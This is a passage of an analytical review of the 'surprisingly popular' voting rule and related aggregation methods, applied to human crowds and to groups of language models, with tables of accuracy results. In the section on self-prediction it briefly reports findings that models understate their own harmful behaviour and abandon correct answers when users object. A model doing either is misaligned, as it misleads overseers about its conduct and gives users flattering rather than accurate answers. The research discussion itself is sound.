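| Answer with the more confident supporters | 0 | 11 | 90 |
| Minimal pivoting | 0 | 5 | 103 |
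| Surprisingly popular rule | 1 | 6 | 81 |
| Answer of the group that predicts better | 0 | 2 | 79 |

The surprisingly popular rule corrected most of the majority's wrong answers on state capitals and overturned only one correct answer. On school science, it made 29 percent fewer errors than a majority vote and 10 percent fewer than the confidence method. Its advantage over a majority vote depended on difficulty. It made four errors to the majority's three on the easiest 100 statements, but 15 to the majority's 29 on the 100 of medium difficulty.

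The new rule made two fewer errors in 500 than the surprisingly popular rule, a difference too small to show that it is better in general. Minimal pivoting was designed for numerical estimates, which may be why it helped less on the science statements.

### Forecasts are a harder test

Nobody can know who will win next week's game in the way that some people know a state capital. Lee, Danileiko and Vi tested the rule on all 256 games of the 2017 National Football League (NFL) season, using people who described themselves as extremely knowledgeable. Their 2018 paper reported that the rule predicted 174 games correctly, slightly more than a majority vote, but they later found a coding error. *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* lowered the figure to 170, slightly below the 172.5 for a majority vote of the same people, with ties counted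 as half.

One game from the corrigendum shows how fragile the rule can be. Only 22 percent of the self-described experts picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the average prediction of that share was 20 percent, so the rule picked the Browns, who lost. There were only 12 to 33 such experts each week, so one fewer vote for the Browns would probably have changed the rule's pick.

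In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) reported three preregistered studies, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. They measured people's knowledge with both a quiz and self-ratings. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Events | Respondents | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
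|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 NFL games | All (students) | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 |
| | Best quiz scores | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| 110 US elections | All (Mechanical Turk workers) | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| | Self-described experts | 77.3 | 76.4 | 71.8 |
| | Best quiz scores | 79.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| 465 basketball games | All (mostly recruited from fan forums) | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 |

The surprisingly popular rule did best in the groups with demonstrated knowledge, but only by small margins. It correctly predicted 2.5 more football games, 3.5 more elections and 6.5 more basketball games than a majority vote. For students predicting football and self-described experts predicting elections, it did worse than both alternatives. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. They also changed their plan for the basketball study and treat it as partly exploratory. Statistical forecasts from the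 website FiveThirtyEight beat the rule in all three studies.

The gains are probably small because forecasting questions rarely divide people into those who know the answer and those who don't. Someone who says that Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg, and expects few others to agree, probably knows a fact that the majority lacks. People who pick an underdog may also expect few others to agree, but they often have no better information than the majority. The rule treats both cases the same way, so it can reject a favourite that really was more likely to win.

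## Do asked-for predictions help when the crowd is made of models?

The surprisingly popular rule can correct a mistaken human crowd if some people know the right answer and expect most others to get it wrong. The same procedure is easy to run on language models, because a model can be prompted to estimate how other models will answer. But models often share their errors, so a group of them may not contain an informed minority.

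The results so far are discouraging. The rule has done about as well as a majority vote on several types of yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on code review.

### Five models and four sets of questions

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five open models: Google's Gemma-3-4B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The models answered 335 questions with two possible answers:

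- 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on many subjects
- 100 from BoolQ, which asks about facts
- 100 from Com2Sense, which asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense
- 100 from Predict-the-Future, a new set about events that happened after the models' training data ended.

Each model answered every question 25 times at temperature 1. In response to separate prompts, it predicted what percentage of language models would answer yes and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared five ways of choosing an answer: the majority vote, the surprisingly popular rule, the single most confident response, and votes weighted by either confidence or predicted popularity.

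They applied each method to each model's 25 answers separately, and to all 125 answers from the five models together. No method was consistently best in either case. This table gives the percentage of right answers in the single-model results, averaged over the models.

| Method | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Predict-the-Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no vote | 20 | 72 | 64 | 51 |
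| Majority vote | 19 | 74 | 46 | 50 |
| Most confident response | 16 | 72 | 48 | 52 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 16 | 74 | 46 | 51 |
| Popularity-weighted vote | 19 | 72 | 44 | 49 |
| Surprisingly popular rule | 19 | 74 | 50 | 50 |

There are 19 combinations of model and question set, because Gemma has no Com2Sense results. The surprisingly popular rule scored higher than a majority vote in nine of them, lower in nine and the same in one.

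The study could easily miss a modest benefit on any one set, because a score on 100 questions has a margin of error of about nine points. In Prelec and colleagues' human experiments, the rule made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. An equal reduction in errors here would raise the BoolQ score from 74 to 79 percent, which is within that margin. Still, wins and losses were evenly split, so the results show no sign of a benefit.

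The rule could rarely differ from a majority vote, because each model's answers varied little. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9 percent of cases. When nearly all 25 answers match, the rule can overturn the majority answer only if the model predicts even more agreement. The program also counted a missing prediction as 50 percent, which pushes the result towards the majority answer.

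The procedure differed from the human one in two ways that may matter. In human studies, the same person votes and predicts, but here the models predicted in response to a new prompt that didn't include any earlier answer. If one sample correctly named Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania, the model couldn't use that answer to predict that other samples would get it wrong. The prompt also called for predictions about language models in general, even when all the votes came from one model.

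Pooling doesn't create a large crowd either. If each model nearly always repeats itself, 125 answers amount to about five votes. In the earlier example, where 70 percent of people vote yes when the true answer is no, the rule was wrong about 12 percent of the time with 30 independent voters and would be wrong about 35 percent with five.

The Com2Sense scores need particular caution. A single answer from gpt-oss-120b was right 65 percent of the time, but its majority vote was right on only 41 percent of questions. Both scores can be correct only if, on the questions the majority got wrong, an average of about 40 percent of the model's samples were right. With votes that close, repeating the poll would change about one majority in six. But on Com2Sense, the most common answer changed between temperatures in only 1.5 percent of cases, averaged over all the models. The gap between the two scores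 therefore probably comes from a difference in how the researchers collected or counted the answers.

### Does reversing the rule work on Humanity's Last Exam?

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues make two claims about Humanity's Last Exam that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, they report that reversing the surprisingly popular rule, so that it returns the answer it would normally reject, gives 80 percent accuracy, and they conclude that the rule's signal points away from the truth on this set. But in an appendix, they write that the models do have the informed minority the rule requires, and that the rule "yields large gains" on the same set.

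The single-model results contradict the appendix. The rule scored between 8 and 29 percent and never beat a majority vote by more than about two questions. Each question has two possible answers, so a score of 80 percent for the reversed rule means the original scored 20 percent, or about seven of the 35 questions.

The appendix may refer to the pooled answers. Elsewhere, the paper reports 5.7 percent accuracy on this set (two of 35 correct) without naming the method. If that was the pooled majority vote, the surprisingly popular rule raised the score from two to seven. That would be a large relative gain but poor evidence of an informed minority, since tossing a coin would get 17 or 18 right.

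The claim about reversal fits the other figures, but it isn't specific to this rule. The majority vote was right 19 percent of the time on average, so reversing it would score 81 percent. Reversing the most confident response would score 84 percent. Any method that mostly follows the models' answers will score well when reversed on questions that the models mostly get wrong.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also say that the reversed rule performs at or near chance on the other sets. Their single-model results imply otherwise for BoolQ, where the rule was right about 74 percent of the time, so its reverse would be right about 26 percent. They are right that a signal can't serve as a verifier if it works on BoolQ but fails on Humanity's Last Exam. But the majority vote has the same problem, so the result doesn't show that asking for predictions made things worse.

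### The exam selected questions that models failed

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are low partly because of how the questions were chosen. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen in which several leading models attempted each question before submission. Only questions that the models failed went on to human reviewers, though multiple-choice questions could also pass if the models did worse than random guessing on average. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 logged attempts.

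Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took their 35 questions, all with yes-or-no answers, from the part of the exam that requires an exact answer. A model can fail such a question only by giving the opposite of the official answer or no clear answer, so the screening models should nearly all have given the same wrong answer to each question. The set is therefore useful for studying shared errors, but it can't show how often a voting rule would fail on ordinary questions.

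Screening also raises the share of questions with an incorrect answer key. Suppose 3 percent of submitted yes-or-no questions have the answer reversed, and the screening models all give the true answer to 80 percent of questions. For every 100 submissions, the screen keeps about 19 correctly marked questions that the models got wrong and about two wrongly marked ones that they got right. About 11 percent of the surviving questions have the wrong key, although human reviewers may catch some of them.

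Wrong answer keys are a real problem in this exam. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions, approving 668 without changes, revising 1,143 and classing 689 as uncertain. Most of the faulty official answers in the revised questions were simply incorrect, and the paper lists reversed true-or-false answers as one kind of error. On questions with a corrected problem or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14 to 52 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 19 to 49 percent.

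It's unclear how many of the 35 yes-or-no questions are marked with the wrong answer in the key. On any that are, a model marked wrong may be right, and a rule that selects its answer will score lower than it should.

The low scores are still some evidence of shared error. Most of the five models came out after the exam, so they had no part in the screening. If their errors were unrelated to those of the earlier models, they would have got about half the questions right by guessing at random. Their single answers were right only 10 to 28 percent of the time, which suggests that they repeated many of the earlier models' mistakes, unless faulty answer keys account for most of the gap.

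*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, appears to be a later version of the same study. Stanford AI Lab (2026) shared a post in which Jessica Chudnovsky, who co-wrote *Consensus is Not Verification*, announced it as "our" paper. The ICML paper's lay summary has the same main conclusion, that polling more models usually doesn't make answers more truthful. The summary doesn't include the claims about reversing the rule or about large gains on Humanity's Last Exam.

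### Forecasting without new evidence

On Predict-the-Future, all the methods scored close to 50 percent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard this as their clearest negative result, because a successful voting rule should reveal any hidden expertise. But a single answer was right only 51 percent of the time, so there may have been no expertise to reveal. The questions were about events that the models' training data didn't cover, and the prompt gave them no new information.

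AI systems that look for evidence forecast much better than this. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark.

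The comparison with Predict-the-Future is loose because the bots used newer models and answered different questions. The selection of bots also makes them look better. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bot team in the spring tournament consisted of those that had finished in the top ten.

Even so, the chance-level result on Predict-the-Future shows only that five open models without current information gained nothing by voting. It doesn't set a limit on what models can forecast. Sheer numbers didn't help the Metaculus bots either, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question.

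### Models predict one another better than they predict the truth

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that the models' estimates of how many would answer yes correlated strongly with the actual votes, but their confidence correlated only weakly with whether they were right. They conclude that predicting what others will say is a separate ability from recognising the truth.

At least part of this result has a simpler explanation. A model that predicts others will share its answer will be accurate about the votes whenever models agree, even if it has no information about the other models. But these predictions can't help correct the majority, because the rule can do that only if the majority predicts more agreement than the minority does.

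Models also shared errors in maths. When several models got a question from the MATH set wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53 percent of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that voting succeeds in maths because a verifier can filter out wrong answers. But Wang and colleagues' gains on school maths came from voting without a verifier. Voting helps when the right answer is the model's most common one, whether or not anyone can check it.

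Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether models agree even when no answer is correct. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each string to the models and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. The correlation between different models' choices was as high as 0.35. The pattern was similar at temperatures of 0 and 1.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for how often each model chooses each letter. A shared preference for the letter C, for example, wouldn't by itself raise kappa. The models must therefore have responded similarly to particular strings.

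One possible reason is that they copied letters from the strings. If the characters were drawn evenly from the 94 printable ones on a standard keyboard, about three quarters of the strings would contain a capital A, B, C or D. The example in the paper has none of these capitals, but it has a lower-case "d" three times. Repeating the experiment with strings without those four letters would test this explanation.

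The control shows that models can agree without sharing any relevant knowledge, but not how much of their agreement on factual questions has the same cause. Two models might both copy a "d" from a random string and still give different answers about Pennsylvania's capital.

### Code review and better calibration

*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu, 2026) tested the surprisingly popular rule and several versions of the Bayesian Truth Serum, the scoring method that rule grew out of. Four language models judged 871 code-review items. All the prediction-based methods were about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. A smaller test on 150 questions from three general benchmarks showed the same pattern.

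The difference was statistically significant. Liu used McNemar's test, which considers only the items that exactly one of two methods gets right, and reported a p-value of 0.0078 for the surprisingly popular rule. The exact version of the test gives this value when there are eight such items and the same method is right on all eight, since 2 × (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.0078. Eight items are also 0.9 percent of 871, which matches the reported gap. The rule therefore probably changed only eight of the majority's verdicts, each from right to wrong.

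The prediction-based methods did improve calibration. Their expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, was 21 to 32 percent lower than that of a majority vote.

Liu attributes both results to the way these methods pull extreme scores towards the middle. Suppose four models all agree on 100 verdicts and are right on 90 of them. Using the vote share as the confidence gives 100 percent, which is ten points too high. A method that lowers the confidence to 93 percent reduces the gap to three points without changing any verdicts.

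Better calibration shows roughly how many unanimous verdicts are wrong, but not which ones. Lowering every unanimous score to 93 percent would do just as well, so the benefit may not come from information in the predictions.

Liu also points out that language models don't fit the assumptions behind the truth serum. They aren't strategic agents trying to earn its payments, and they share much of their training data, so their judgments aren't independent even given the true answer.

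### When every model has the same hint

The earlier example with two possible worlds shows how much damage this dependence can do. 90 percent of people get a yes hint if the true answer is yes, and 70 percent get one if the true answer is no. People with a yes hint expect 81 percent of the votes to be yes.

Suppose the respondents are language models trained on the same misleading text, and all receive the same hint. They still predict as if each had received a separate hint.

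| Crowd | True answer | Yes votes | Average prediction | Rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hints | No | 70% | 79% | No |
| Separate hints | Yes | 90% | 81% | Yes |
| All have the yes hint | No | 100% | 81% | Yes |
| All have the yes hint | Yes | 100% | 81% | Yes |

In the third row, yes is wrong but gets 19 percentage points more votes than predicted, so the rule selects it. The fourth row has the same votes and predictions, but yes is right, so no calculation based on these numbers can distinguish the two cases.

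When all the models share one hint, the surprisingly popular rule always gives the same answer as a majority vote. If the two answers are equally likely at the start, both methods are right 60 percent of the time, the average of 90 and 30 percent. If each model had a separate hint and the crowd were large enough, the surprisingly popular rule would almost always be right.

The models don't all need to share a hint for the rule to fail. Suppose the true answer is no, and a fraction c of a large crowd relies on a common hint that says yes, while the rest have separate hints. The share of yes votes is then

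c + 0.7 × (1 − c) = 0.7 + 0.3c.

Yes needs more than 80 percent of the votes to win, so the rule makes the wrong choice when c exceeds one third. If each model has a one-in-three chance of relying on the common hint, the correlation between two models' errors is only about 0.11 (one third squared). Kohli measured an average of 0.39 among nine judges, and Chen measured 0.42 among six models. Those figures aren't directly comparable to 0.11, because they partly reflect differences in difficulty between questions, but they give little reason to expect the rule to work well.

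The problem remains even if the models know they share a hint. They would predict 100 percent yes votes and all vote yes, so there would be no gap between predicted and actual votes for the rule to use.

### One model asked repeatedly

Repeated samples from one model are an extreme case of a shared hint, because they all come from the same weights. Suppose a model answers yes with probability q, and its average prediction of its own yes share is g. With enough samples, the actual share approaches q, and the rule selects yes when

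q > g.

If the model predicts its own behaviour perfectly, q and g are equal, and the gap is zero whether its usual answer is right or wrong. Any gap therefore measures how badly the model predicts its own answers. The gap could help to detect errors only if the model mispredicts itself differently when its usual answer is wrong than when it is right.

| | Actual share of its usual answer | Predicted share | Rule selects |
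|---|---|---|---|
| Model underestimates its consistency | 97% | 80% | The usual answer |
| Model knows its consistency | 97% | 97% | Neither |
| Model overestimates its consistency | 97% | 99% | The other answer |

The rule is equivalent to a majority vote if a model always underestimates its consistency, but it rejects all the model's usual answers, including the right ones, if the model always overestimates its consistency. The single-model results from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues look more like the first case, because the rule rarely did better or much worse than a majority vote.

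The best evidence suggests that models don't know much about their own particular behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 model configurations from six companies on nine evaluations of behaviour. One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked each model to predict such rates under different conditions, such as different school and university subjects, and correlated its predictions with its actual behaviour.

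| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its past behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the items and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

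Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI systems in general. A model's predictions correlated only slightly more with its own behaviour (0.27) than with other models' behaviour (0.25). Recent frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves than smaller models were. Models also tended to understate their own harmful behaviour compared with their predictions for a generic AI system.

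These tests measured rates across many situations, whereas the surprisingly popular rule needs a model to predict how often it will give a particular answer to one question, which may be easier. Blandfort and Pawar discuss work by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict properties of their own responses and interpreted the results as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training can improve narrow self-predictions, but it changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict.

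More self-knowledge wouldn't necessarily make the surprisingly popular rule work, though, because it would move g closer to q. For the rule to work with one model, the model's errors in judging itself would have to happen to correlate with which answer is correct.

### The same gap can mean the opposite

If a model's predictions about itself are really predictions about AI systems in general, the gap between its predictions and its actual answers might reflect how its answers differ from those of other models. This could save us from consulting a second model, but the surprisingly popular rule would use the gap in the wrong direction, by favoring answers the model gives more often than it predicts.

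Suppose a model answers in every sample that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, but predicts that only 10 percent of models would give that answer. The votes for 1942 far exceed the prediction, so the rule selects 1942. Under a cross-model check, the same disagreement would be a reason to suspect that answer.

The rule assumes that an unexpected answer comes from private knowledge, as it often does when someone says that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, whereas a cross-model check assumes that an unusual answer is more likely to be a mistake the other models don't share. Hamidieh and colleagues found that measuring disagreement with other models improved the detection of wrong answers, which supports the second assumption for language models on average.

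Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predictions as a warning rather than to choose the answer. A system could look up evidence when a model's predictions indicate a risk of shared error. They didn't test how well this works. When other models are available, asking them directly makes more sense, because their measured behaviour in Blandfort and Pawar's study was a better guide than any model's predictions.

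### What could make self-queries useful?

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making it twice and averaging the results. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compare repeated samples from one model to this "inner crowd" effect, citing a 2018 paper by van Dolder and van den Assem. The effect depends on how much of a person's error changes between attempts.

Suppose a person's average squared error is 100, of which 60 comes from a stable bias and 40 from random variation. Averaging two of the person's estimates reduces this to 80, and even an unlimited number of estimates can't reduce it below 60. Averaging one estimate from each of two people with independent errors reduces it to 50. An inner crowd therefore removes noise but leaves the stable errors, as resampling does with a language model.

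Self-queries are more likely to work if different samples recall different facts. When a model reasons before answering, seven of ten samples might recall only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city, while the other three recall that Harrisburg is the capital. If the program asked each sample for a prediction at the end of the same reasoning, those three could predict that most others would answer yes, and the surprisingly popular rule might select no.

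This would require some of the model's samples to reach the truth and identify the relevant fact as easy to miss, and the misled samples to predict even more agreement than they get. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' results don't rule the idea out, because five models answering without this link between reasoning and prediction don't test it directly.

Even if asking models for predictions worked, it would mainly help with inconsistent errors. Semantic entropy can already flag a question on which samples split seven to three, though it can't identify the right answer. When all the samples are based only on Philadelphia's fame, there is no informed minority to find. Althoubi's results are also a reason for caution, because switching on reasoning made a model's wrong answers more alike.

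Another possibility is to ask a model to predict what people believe. Its training data may include many articles explaining that some popular claim is a myth, so it could predict that most people get the answer wrong. Suppose it gives the myth as its answer in 60 percent of samples but predicts that 85 percent of people would. The myth is then less common in the samples than predicted, so the rule rejects it.

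But the votes now come from a model's samples while the predictions are about people, so Prelec and colleagues' proof no longer applies. If the model gives the myth as its answer in every sample, the myth's 100 percent share exceeds the predicted share, and the rule selects it again. The method can also reject obvious truths. If a model answers in 98 percent of samples that Paris is the capital of France, but predicts that 99 percent of people would give that answer, the rule selects the wrong answer.

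A sample from a model also differs from a person's opinion. The essay *How do LLMs give truthful answers?* loosely compares the way a language model answers with methods that combine many human judgments, including the Bayesian Truth Serum. If that comparison is right, much of the combining happens before the model answers. Repeated samples then draw on one combined view and don't recover the separate opinions of the people whose writing went into it.

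Knowledge of human misconceptions might be more useful as a source of related questions. After a model repeatedly gives the same answer, a program could ask it whether that answer is a common myth and check whether the two responses contradict each other. This could help with errors like those that Simhi and colleagues found, where a model has learned the right answer but doesn't give it in a particular setting. If the model has learned the myth as fact and never learned a correction, it will probably also answer that it isn't a myth.

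## Can patterns in past answers replace asked-for predictions?

Models predict one another's answers poorly when asked, but a program can measure how their answers are related from past responses. If two models have answered the same few thousand questions, the program can count how often they agree and which answers from one tend to go with which answers from the other. It doesn't need an answer key. These counts provide second-order information, like the predictions people give in a surprisingly popular vote, without requiring the models to make predictions.

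Methods that use patterns in past answers usually beat a plain majority vote, mainly because they identify which models are more accurate on average. That helps little on a question that misleads most of the models.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

The classic method comes from A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each respondent's error rates against them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable respondents, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

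A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose that models answer yes-or-no questions, err independently, and are equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. If two models have accuracies x₁ and x₂ and agree on a share c₁₂ of questions, then

2c₁₂ − 1 = (2x₁ − 1)(2x₂ − 1).

Three models give three such equations, enough to solve for all three accuracies. Say the first and second models agree on 74 percent of questions, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. Then (2x₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first model is right 90 percent of the time, provided it is better than chance. The second and third models are then right 80 and 70 percent of the time.

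If the 90 percent model is grouped with two identical copies of the 70 percent model, the copies agree with each other on every question and with the 90 percent model on 66 percent. The same equations then give an estimated accuracy of 100 percent for the copies and 66 percent for the 90 percent model. The calculation assumes that models agree only because they are right or by coincidence, so it counts the copies' shared errors as evidence of their accuracy.

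*A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends the Dawid–Skene method to language models by adding their answer probabilities and the similarity of their answers, and reports better detection of false answers than earlier methods. According to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), most extensions of the method still assume that votes are independent once the true answer and features such as difficulty are fixed. *The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark without an answer key, weights each judge by how much the other judges agree with it. The paper lists as a limitation that a misunderstanding shared by the judges "reads as truth".

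### The best weights for a vote

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, ask how much weight each model should get if its accuracy is known. They shuffle the answer options, so that no letter is more likely to be right, and assume that the models err independently given the right answer. With K options, the best weight for a model with accuracy x is

w = log[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)].

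Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the answers is right more often. With two options, models that are right 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time get weights of 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. The best model's answer wins unless the other three all give the other answer, in which case it loses by 2.65 to 2.20.

If all the accuracies are equal, the weights are too, and a majority vote is already the best rule. Ai and colleagues apply this result to repeated samples from one model. Because the samples are interchangeable, past answers give no reason to prefer one over another, so the method can't improve on ordinary self-consistency.

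Ai and colleagues give two ways to estimate the models' accuracies without an answer key. One finds the accuracies that best fit the observed rates of agreement, much like the three-model calculation above. The other uses a new voting rule to combine the models' answers, then treats the results as a provisional answer key.

### The inverse surprisingly popular rule

The new rule is a variant of the surprisingly popular rule. Ai and colleagues apply the original rule to models by calculating predictions from past answers instead of asking for them. If model j has answered "yes", they use past answers to estimate how likely each other model is to answer "yes" too. Averaging these probabilities over j and adding them up over the models gives an expected number of votes for each option. The original rule picks the option whose actual votes exceed its expected number by the most.

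The inverse rule differs only in that it calculates the expected votes as if each model j had given a different answer from the one it gave.

With two options, both rules reduce to weighted votes. Let c be a model's average rate of agreement with the others. A vote for "yes" adds one to the count for "yes". Under the original rule it also raises the expected count, by more if the model usually agrees with the rest. The algebra works out as follows:

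- Under the original rule, each model's vote has a weight of 1 − c, its average rate of disagreement.
- Under the inverse rule, the weight is c, its average rate of agreement.

Ai and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models that are always right and two that guess between two options. Each accurate model agrees with the other every time and with each guesser half the time, so its c is 2/3. Each guesser agrees with every other model half the time, so its c is 1/2. The rules differ only when both guessers are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time and leaves a 2–2 tie.

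| Rule | Weight for the right answer | Weight for the wrong answer | Accuracy over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 2 | 2 | 87.5% |
| Original rule | 1/3 + 1/3 | 1/2 + 1/2 | 75% |
| Inverse rule | 2/3 + 2/3 | 1/2 + 1/2 | 100% |

Despite its name, the inverse rule is different from reversing the original rule's choice, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did on Humanity's Last Exam. If all four models answer "yes", the inverse rule returns "yes", while reversing the original rule's choice would return "no".

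The four-model example also shows why the inverse rule needs the models' errors to be independent. Suppose instead that the first two models are copies of a single guesser, the third is always right and the fourth guesses. The copies always agree, and every other pair agrees half the time, as before. No number of past answers could distinguish this group from the original one. The inverse rule still gives the first two models the most weight, but it is now right only half the time, even though the third model is always right.

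### What the theorem compares

Ai and colleagues prove that the right answer's expected margin is largest under the inverse rule, smaller under a majority vote, and smallest under the original rule. The margin is the number of votes for the right answer minus the number the rule predicts for it, which for a majority vote is an equal share of the votes. The proof assumes that errors are independent and that every model is at least as accurate as random guessing.

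A rule can have a larger expected margin without being more accurate. For example, if three models have equal weights and are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, all three rules always return the majority's answer, so they are equally accurate. But the expected margin is 1.22 for the inverse rule, 0.90 for a majority vote and 0.58 for the original rule.

When the models differ in accuracy, the rules can give different answers. Ai and colleagues simulated 10,000 questions with four models that were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time. With two options, the original rule was right on 79.9 percent of questions, a majority vote on 85.1 percent and the inverse rule on 90.5 percent. The best weights, calculated from the true accuracies, reached 91.4 percent. With ten options, the inverse rule's lead over a majority vote shrank to about one percentage point.

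### Why the misled majority drops out

These results seem to contradict the human experiments, where the original rule corrected many of the majority's mistakes. Ai and colleagues suggest that language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves less for the rule to correct. But the set-up also removes the information the original rule needs.

In the Philadelphia example, that information was the gap between how much agreement the majority and the minority expected. Averaging over many shuffled questions erases the gap. If two models agree on 90 percent of past questions, the predicted agreement is 90 percent whether one of them has just answered "Philadelphia" or "Harrisburg". With these predictions, the original rule becomes a majority vote if the models are equally accurate, and favours whichever models agree least with the rest if their accuracy differs.

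The independence assumption also excludes the same case. If models err independently and each is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only by chance. But a misconception makes many models likely to be wrong on the same question.

Ai and colleagues extend their theorems to questions of varying difficulty, which allows errors to cluster on hard questions. In this version, a model with ability β gives the right answer to a question of easiness α with probability

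e^(αβ) / (K − 1 + e^(αβ)).

Since α and β can't be negative, this probability never falls below 1/K, so even the hardest question only reduces a model to guessing. The theory still doesn't cover questions that most models get wrong because a false answer attracts them, as Philadelphia attracts people asked for the capital of Pennsylvania.

### Results on real questions

Ai and colleagues tested the methods on three datasets:

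- **UltraFeedback:** 56,380 pairs of chatbot responses, where the model picks the better one.
- **MMLU:** 109,820 four-option exam questions.
- **ARMMAN:** 11,785 records from an Indian maternal health programme, where the model predicts whether a woman will listen to the next automated call.

The experiments used a stronger and a weaker model from each of four families (GPT, Qwen, Llama and Phi). The table gives the percentage of answers that the four stronger models got right.

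| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| Original surprisingly popular rule | 72.3 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| Inverse rule | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.1 | 90.1 | 85.5 |
| Best weights, estimated without a key | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Best single model | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |

The gains over a majority vote are statistically significant but only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The 1979 method achieves roughly half to three quarters of these gains. On MMLU, the best single model beat every combination, although a user would need an answer key to know which model that was.

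Weaker groups gained more, up to 14 points on ARMMAN. But the estimated weights scored exactly 84.30 percent in all four groups that included both GPT-3.5 and the larger Phi model, regardless of which Qwen and Llama models were with them. The weights probably favored one model, most likely Phi, so heavily that it alone determined the answer. Finding the best model without an answer key is useful, but it doesn't combine information from several models.

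The original rule did better than the theory predicts on UltraFeedback, where it beat a majority vote in 15 of the 16 possible groups, but it lost in all 16 on MMLU. A preference for certain letters may explain the difference. GPT-3.5 chose option A 76 percent of the time on ARMMAN, and Ai and colleagues observed position biases on the other datasets too. If models choose A too often, the rule's expected vote for A, which is based on past answers, will be high, so the rule favours B in a close vote. The surprisingly popular idea is meant to make this kind of correction, but here the correction relies on a bias that recurs across questions, and a false belief about one subject leaves no such pattern in the averages.

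The methods still beat a majority vote when the groups contained two models from each of two families, so some dependence between models doesn't eliminate the average gain.

### When at least two models share a wrong answer

The most relevant test for shared errors uses 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four stronger models chose the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 17.2 percent of them, the inverse rule on 18.7 percent and the estimated weights on 24.8 percent.

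Almost all of the gain of more than seven points must come from breaking ties, so it is weak evidence of progress against shared errors. When two of the four models choose the same wrong option, at most two can be right, so a majority vote can succeed only by winning a 2–2 tie. If the majority vote broke ties at random and won half of them, about 34 percent of these questions were ties. On that assumption, the estimated weights broke about 72 percent of the ties correctly, and the inverse rule about 54 percent.

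On the other two thirds of the subset, at most one model was right. When two models give the same wrong answer, weights like these can't select a single right answer over it unless one model is far more accurate than the others. The inverse rule can never do this with four models, because its weights are too similar for one vote to outweigh two.

The subset also contains about 98 percent of the majority vote's errors on MMLU. So when four good models vote and the result is wrong, at least two of them have nearly always made the same mistake, and in most of those cases no reweighting can recover the correct answer.

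The inverse rule's poor result on the subset is partly unexplained. In the full dataset, when only one of the inverse rule and the majority vote was right, the inverse rule was right 70 percent of the time. Ai and colleagues re-ran the methods on the subset. If they also re-estimated the patterns there, the rule was learning from questions on which agreement usually signaled error.

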